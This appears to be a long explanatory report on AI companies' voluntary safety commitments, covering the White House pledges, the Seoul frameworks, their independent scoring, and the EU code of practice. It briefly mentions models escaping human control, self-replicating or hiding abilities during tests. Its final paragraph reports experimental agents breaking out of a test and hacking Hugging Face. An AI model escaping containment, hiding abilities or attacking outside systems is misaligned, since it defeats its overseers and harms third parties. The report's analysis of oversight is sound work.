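FedScoop had asked all 16 signatories before the inauguration whether they would stick to their commitments. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI did not answer the question but said it was committed to working with the new administration. IBM replied by arguing against burdensome rules such as mandatory third-party audits. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan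 of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered.

A few weeks after the inauguration, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour them. By late August, Anthropic had the commitments back on its published list. The same page has notes linking the company's practices to particular promises, such as the G7 code, but none mentions the 2023 commitments, so readers would have to work out which practice was supposed to fulfil which commitment.

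Little can be inferred about Anthropic's conduct from this episode, since a company can delete a web page and keep testing its models. But Anthropic needed no permission to remove the list, just as Google needed none to drop its pledge on weapons, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* found no sign that Anthropic had given notice.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

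The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, so outsiders had to look for evidence themselves. Some asked the companies directly. Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, include a December 2024 request to Amazon's press office for a statement on its progress. Wang and colleagues worked from what companies had already published, and in August 2025 released the first comprehensive assessment of all 16 signatories.

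The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on words quoted from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company stores weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Where the original wording was too vague to score, the researchers added criteria. To get the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

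The researchers assessed 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 decisions. They accepted only information that a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. They then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed, and read the pages it found. For questions about a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

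Two of the researchers scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a verdict. Wang and colleagues call this rate of agreement substantial, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half of a set of yes-or-no questions, so the rate is only about midway between chance and complete agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If people who have studied the text closely disagree this often, a company can easily choose a reading that suits it.

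### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 53.3%. Even OpenAI did not get the point for reporting its model's limitations, which is part of the one commitment that is mainly about publishing.

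| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

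The last row is uncertain because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently on model weight security. They give it zero in the text of the study, which makes the average 17%, but full marks in their detailed score tables, which makes the average 23%. Either way, companies do worst on this commitment, and at least ten of them score zero.

The 92% average score for the watermark commitment is a misleading measure of how many companies had built a watermark. Half of the signatories did not make models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full points by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Anthropic received all four of its watermark points by default, but its overall score hardly depends on them. Without them, it would have had 20 of the remaining 26 points, or 77% instead of 80%.

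The low score for red-teaming matters because testing is the first commitment and the one most directly about dangerous models. Six companies got no points for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the researchers that their tests covered every kind of risk on the White House list. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

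The overall scores weight every indicator equally, so public reporting is worth seven points and red-teaming three. A company therefore gains more from publishing a thorough description of a model than from testing it thoroughly. If each commitment counted equally, the average company would score 49%.

### Membership and signing date

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. Each scored at least 66%, and their average was 74.4%. The other ten averaged 40.7%, and none scored above 60%.

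Members earned some of those points by belonging to the Forum, because two indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and most companies that passed them did so through the Forum. But those two points out of 30 can account for less than seven of the almost 34 percentage points between the groups. The members also include some of the largest technology companies and best-known AI developers, which have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to expect scrutiny.

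The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69% against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better. The extra two months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

The two patterns are hard to separate because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than being the kind of company that joins the Forum.

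### Disclosure and conduct

A point in this study means that the researchers found a company document good enough to support a claim. A zero means that they didn't find one, which could be because the company broke its promise, kept it privately, or published a document that was too hard to find on its website. Adobe said that it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, and may have done so very well, but it received no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

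Companies can most easily defend secrecy about model weights. Explaining exactly how they guard the weights may help a thief, and they had promised to protect the weights, not to describe the protection. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators. Others could probably disclose more without much danger. Still, the very low average for this commitment mostly shows that the public doesn't know how secure the weights are.

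A company can also score well on a commitment and still carry it out poorly. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming and for rewarding people who report flaws. Yet a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post* that "we basically failed at the process" and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

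OpenAI may have changed its bounty programme in the five months before the scoring ended, and one whistleblower's account isn't enough to establish how good the tests were. But Wang and colleagues' rules would have kept them from using the account even if they had thought it decisive. The rules are fair to companies in one sense, because each company controls the evidence about itself. They also prevent the people most likely to know about a broken promise from affecting the score.

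The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the White House text. Neither company got the point for covering all the listed risks. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a first step towards self-replication.

When a promise is vague, knowing whether a company kept it is less useful. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed the companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with the promise to protect children. They gave Meta the point for working with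 child-protection organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which makes the sexual exploitation of children there impossible to detect. They had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The researchers searched for company actions from the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, and had no earlier scores for comparison. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection replied. It found more red-teaming and watermarking, but according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was not clear what the commitments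 had changed.

The scores are most useful as a measure of how much each company lets outsiders check what it does. Nobody can hold a company to a promise without that evidence, but a ranking of the same companies by how safely they behave might look different.

### Writing commitments that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments. The first is to state precisely what each commitment is meant to achieve and what evidence would show that a company had kept it. They suggest keeping the main text short and putting the details in an appendix, because a long list of requirements could destroy the flexibility that defenders of voluntary measures value. For instance, a government could let a company design its own red-teaming but still specify that it must name the risks it tested for.

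They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company, or at least to its place in the supply chain. The Biden administration partly did this in its 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images, where Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies to show the public what they did, for example in a report six months after signing. Eight of the 16 signatories had described their progress in some form, but the researchers disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without saying that it covered AI systems.

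A standard report with a due date would make such claims easier to find and compare, and the accord the White House obtained in September 2026 does have deadlines. But companies would still be reporting on themselves. An outside reviewer would need access to a company's records and staff to learn whether the red team had a week or three months, or whether anyone delayed a launch because of what it found. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely, and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

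## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the safety frameworks companies published

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had agreed to. The companies promised to say in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to develop or release a model that went beyond that limit. Under the White House list, which the first companies had signed ten months earlier, a company could still release a model after finding and reporting that it was dangerous.

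The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, a deadline that outsiders could check. The companies also reaffirmed most of the White House promises, including the one on AI-generated audio and images, which again did not cover text.

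### What the companies promised

Under paragraph I of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider both what the model can do and how well their safeguards work. They also consider tests by outsiders "as appropriate", so a company can decide that it needs none.

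Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless safeguards reduce it enough. The company has to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and track how close its models are to reaching them. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A footnote lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them.

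Under paragraph III, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Under paragraph IV, they agree to continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguards can achieve this, they agree not to develop or deploy the model at all.

"They" in that sentence means the companies, so each company sets its own limit, estimates the risk left after its safeguards and decides whether the estimate is under the limit. The second company in the earlier worked example had a residual risk of 2 in 1,000 a year, which exceeded the limit of 1 in 1,000. Under the Seoul text, it could have set its limit at 3 in 1,000 and gone ahead. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons, so a company could raise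 its limit after seeing how risky its new model was.

Paragraph IV is also awkward to apply to capability thresholds, which most companies later chose. Safeguards can stop users from getting dangerous help, but the model still has the capability, so it makes little sense to ask whether the residual risk is "below" the threshold. The Seoul text doesn't include the second threshold, for the safeguards themselves, that the Frontier Model Forum later described.

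In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to give people the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments (VI). They will publish how they carry them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They will also explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing risks and checking that the company follows its framework (VIII), so a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy this paragraph by saying so.

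Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Three of them had yet to provide access by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

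According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU set out in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Under shared thresholds, companies would still have measured their own risk but could not have chosen the limit. Companies still use their own thresholds in the frameworks they have published since then.

### Who published a framework

Three companies had frameworks before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul announcement. Several others finished close to the deadline, including Meta, which published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened.

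About a month after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from companies among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. The other two came from companies that had joined later, the American start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead of writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

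Six signatories had not published a safety framework. Four of them, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had signed in Seoul, and the other two, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined afterwards. Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, had said in the official announcement that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in Paris.

The Seoul record is still better evidence that voluntary commitments work than anything from the White House list. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare with their own, whereas the number of safety frameworks rose from three to twelve in less than a year, and most of the new ones came from companies that had promised to write them. Some companies might have written frameworks anyway, since METR had been promoting the idea since 2023 and binding rules were coming in Europe.

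The number of companies with frameworks has hardly changed since. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve, and METR counted twelve again in December. Williams and colleagues worked with thirteen, presumably because they used slightly different criteria. By July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Publishing one was the most easily checked promise in the Seoul text, but no government had the power to penalise them for breaking it.

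Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported that Lisa Soder of the policy group Interface complained in Paris that companies used phrases such as "we may decide" when they wrote about sharing information with governments. Companies that met the deadline had also not necessarily focused on the same issues. Sara Hooker, Cohere's vice-president of research, said that her company had concentrated on privacy, security, data and languages, while others had focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks".

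### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as of December 2025. The most widely covered danger is biological or chemical weapons, which every company except Cohere mentions. Ten companies cover cyberattacks, and Cohere covers malicious software. Six cover AI that automates AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Fewer cover models that escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale.

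| Element | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
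| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model comes close to a capability threshold, the company protects the weights more strictly and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds back the model.

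Testing is useful only if it finds what a determined user could find. A model that refuses a dangerous request in an ordinary test may comply after someone retrains it or gives it better tools. Seven companies therefore say they will try to draw out a model's full ability when they test it. The other five do not say this, so they could judge a model to be below a threshold that it would cross under more thorough testing.

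Companies also describe the same danger differently. Microsoft rates a model as "high" risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science or technology education who wants to make a known weapon. G42's threshold for biological weapons covers help to a person with only introductory experience of biology, or help with designing much more damaging new weapons. If a model could help a science graduate and not a beginner, it would reach Microsoft's level but might not reach G42's.

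The last element that companies promised in Seoul was a willingness to stop, in the extreme neither developing nor deploying a model. Only six of the twelve frameworks (those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contain conditions for halting both development and deployment. Cohere's has conditions for neither. METR's comparison records whether an element is present, so it counts a loosely worded promise to stop the same as a firm one. It also predates several important revisions, including those that Google DeepMind and Meta made in April 2026.

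### How Google DeepMind accepts residual risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses thresholds called critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches one. The April version added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

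Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, tests them and estimates the risk that remains. For a critical level, it also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal body, which the framework calls only "the appropriate governance function", then decides whether to accept the risk.

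Google DeepMind considers the residual risk from a model that people could misuse acceptable if the safeguards have brought it "to an acceptable level". That is circular, but the company does list what it considers. It looks at how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and other companies' public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

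This is the marginal-risk test described earlier. In the same document, Google DeepMind uses a different baseline to decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold. It compares the harm with a world that has no generative AI. A rival's model therefore can't keep a dangerous model below the threshold, but it can reduce the safeguards that Google DeepMind then considers necessary.

When a model could speed up AI research or escape human control, the list of considerations for accepting the risk of deploying it does not include other companies' models. There is good reason to treat these dangers differently from misuse. A criminal can switch to a rival's less protected model, but a rival's weak safeguards don't change the harm if Google's own model undermines human control inside Google.

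Rivals' conduct still affects security for every type of threshold. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection for each critical capability level, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it will accept a lower level if this matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that strong security has limited value to society unless the whole industry adopts it, because thieves could steal an equivalent model elsewhere. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify its own weak security by pointing to that of the others.

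The framework also covers less than Google promised in Seoul. Paragraph IV applied to further development as well as deployment, but Google DeepMind requires a judgement of the residual risk from misuse only before it offers a model to outsiders. It requires only adequate security to continue developing a model or to use it internally. The Future of Life Institute reports that a reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promises to pause.

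### How Meta accepts residual risk

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, sorts models into three risk levels. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described, "high" if releasing it could contribute, and "critical" mainly if continuing to develop it could. Meta will release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to that of a moderate one.

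Meta's target is therefore clearer than Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". Meta also gives example thresholds. For one test involving information that could support biological weapons, its criteria for accepting the risk include that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests, and at least 40% when someone uses typical attacks to get past the safeguards. An outsider with access to the results could check whether a model had met these thresholds.

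A model could meet Meta's example criteria while giving unsafe answers to 20% of the ordinary requests and 60% of those made with an attack. Meta describes these percentages as illustrative and may demand higher scores from more capable models. An unsafe answer is only one part of the difficult process of building a weapon, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how many attackers would succeed. But Meta does not explain how it got from these percentages to a judgement that the remaining risk is low.

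Meta does not list weaker safeguards at other companies as a reason to accept more residual risk. Its framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so an outcome is not excluded because a competitor's model already makes it possible. Competitors' models can still affect Meta's measurements of risk. Meta may use uplift studies, which compare a group attempting a task with the new model to a control group working without it, and it allows the control group to use existing AI models.

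The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, 30% with a rival's public model and 35% with Meta's new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with no AI, but only five compared with a control group that has the rival's model, which Meta might not regard as a substantial contribution. Under Google DeepMind's approach, the same model would more easily reach the threshold, but the rival's weak safeguards could then count in favour of releasing it.

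Meta's April revision made the framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning be an essential factor in it, to reach the upper levels. Now a substantial contribution is enough, so more models should reach them. Meta also added loss of human control to the dangers the framework covers and named the executives who make the decisions.

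For models with critical risk, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". In the old text, which METR quotes, Meta wrote that if it could not reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in its table. The new sentence is almost the same but omits "stop development and". Meta still says it will continue only if the risk is acceptable, and read strictly, this means it must stop otherwise. But it has removed the explicit commitment to stop, which would have been the easiest to hold it to. Its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can also approve a release without a board vote.

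### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The companies could therefore triple the median score by adopting each other's practices, but they would still fall well short of the standard that SaferAI had taken from other industries.

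| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had thought of, so their estimates of the risk left after safeguards cover little beyond a fixed list of dangers. For the danger of losing control of AI, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

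Companies also scored poorly on oversight. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In a bank or an airline, risk executives and internal auditors can challenge a decision that suits the business but looks unsafe. The researchers also found that many companies avoided firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider", and did not make clear who had the final word or a veto.

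Like Wang and colleagues, SaferAI assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct. The researchers also acknowledge that they mainly checked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involved judgement. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, and the December scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on documents those companies have since replaced.

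### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers much more than safety frameworks. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower policies, military work and harm that their products have allegedly caused. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June, and each graded the areas they knew about. Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's questionnaire.

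On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored highest overall with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. xAI, China's DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, each got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

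The Institute's B- for Anthropic looks much better than the 34% SaferAI gave it, even though the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index. SaferAI's percentage measures how much of a demanding standard the framework meets, criterion by criterion. The Institute's grade is the average of its experts' opinions, and each expert weighted the indicators as they thought right. Anthropic had also changed its framework between the two assessments. Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but they share so much material that their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would provide.

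The overall index also depends partly on the Institute's view of what a responsible company should support. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject the ban and still run its safety tests well. Like SaferAI, the Institute relies mostly on public information and can't verify what companies claim.

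Most important for the Seoul commitments, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

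### Whether the field is too young to do better

Companies can reply that it is unfair to judge them by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. Those industries built their methods over decades, with long records of accidents and near misses, while most AI frameworks are less than two years old. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing, and Microsoft gives a similar reason for describing its thresholds in words rather than numbers.

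The reply is most convincing for numerical limits on catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues explained that nobody can yet estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic with much confidence, so a company that published a limit of one in a million might only be presenting a guess as an estimate. SaferAI's results fit this, since even the best practices combined would score lower on risk analysis than in any other area.

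The argument that companies need better science first is much less convincing for governance. A company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer, give internal auditors access to its safety tests or write down who can block a release. Companies could also gain most in governance by copying one another, from a median of 20% to as much as 75%. A company can also state a measurable standard for safeguards without knowing the probability of disaster, as Meta's refusal rates show.

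Waiting for the field to mature also carries a particular risk in AI. Airlines learned from crashes that were terrible but limited. SaferAI's researchers point out that some AI harms could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from them, and that advanced models might hide dangerous abilities during tests. A company that can't measure its residual risk well has reason to leave a wider margin below its limit. HSE similarly advises looking for safeguards beyond established good practice when a technology is new.

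## The EU code of practice and California's law on company safety frameworks

No government could penalise Mistral or Zhipu for missing the Seoul deadline, because their commitment to publish a safety framework was voluntary. Companies still write their own frameworks, but officials in the EU and California can now use them as evidence, and California can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't follow its framework.

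### A voluntary code for binding duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It adds further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The act gives little detail on how to meet these duties.

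The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, details how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as "a voluntary tool" for companies to demonstrate that they comply with the act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter likewise call it one way to comply with the duties on systemic risk, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company may refuse to sign, but it must then show the Commission another way that it meets those duties.

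A company that signs the code relies on following it as proof of compliance. If the company ignores its own framework, it loses that proof and may also have broken Article 55, even though signing doesn't turn the framework into law. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

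### How a signatory judges risk

Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for this framework, with example wording and blanks to fill in, so a company can produce the document without much effort.

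The company then identifies the risks its model could pose. It has to consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each, it tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate may be in words rather than numbers.

Next, the company compares the results with its **systemic risk tiers**, a version of the capability thresholds described earlier. It defines the tiers mainly by what a model can do, and they must be measurable. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, which keeps a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. The framework also covers which safeguards each tier requires and when the company expects to reach the next one.

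The company must add a **safety margin** when it applies the tiers, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and people may get around the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a company sets a tier at the point where novices using the model complete 50% of a dangerous task. Novices complete 43% in its tests, but results for earlier models rose by about 10 percentage points once users found better prompts and tools. The company should therefore treat the new model as if it had already reached the tier.

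The last step is to decide whether to proceed with the model. The fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company to specify its criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether the model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before going further. It may need to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, hold back its release or withdraw it from the market, and must then repeat the assessment.

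As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own limit and measures itself against it. The main addition is that, before release, the company sends a report on the model to the AI Office, which has legal powers. In it, the company justifies its decision, explains its safety margin and lists the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A framework that referred only to an "appropriate" level of risk would not meet the requirement for measurable tiers.

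The code may also cover more than some companies' frameworks do. The fourth commitment applies to the model's development, release "and/or" use. Google has signed the code, but Google DeepMind's own framework requires it to judge the residual risk from misuse only before it offers a model to outsiders. Google could argue that "and/or" lets it choose which stages to judge, although that reading would make the reference to development nearly meaningless.

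### State of the art and similarly safe models

Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that signatories to the EU code promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. This standard is stricter than the recognised good practice that HSE expects of British employers.

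The stricter definition matters because common practice is as poor as SaferAI found. The standard also rises as research advances, without amendments to the law. But people can disagree about where the forefront is, and a company accused of falling behind could reply that a new safeguard was still experimental.

Using the best available methods is also not enough, because a signatory must make the risk acceptable. The second company in the earlier worked example had the best safeguards but exceeded the limit. If that limit were the company's own criterion, the company could not release the model under the code.

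Comparison with other models has a limited role in the code. A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model. For example, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company must hire independent outside evaluators unless it shows that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or it can't find a qualified evaluator. To count as similarly safe, the new model must do no better than the reference model on relevant tests of ability, and have no known differences that would make it riskier.

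This exemption is almost the reverse of the marginal-risk argument, under which a rival's careless release can justify weaker safeguards. The code requires that the reference model itself have acceptable risks and that the company know enough about how that model works and what safeguards it has. A company will know this about its own older models but seldom about a competitor's, so the exemption is most useful for small updates and cheaper versions of existing models.

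### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 other, mostly smaller companies had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. No large Chinese developer had signed by then.

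Mistral signed the code, but by July 2026 it had still not published a framework under the Seoul commitments. The code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so Mistral could have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. The code can therefore make a company more accountable to the regulator without giving the public any new information.

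The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes that year as time for companies to work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

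The best-documented case so far involves a notification rather than a penalty. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation after such a report.

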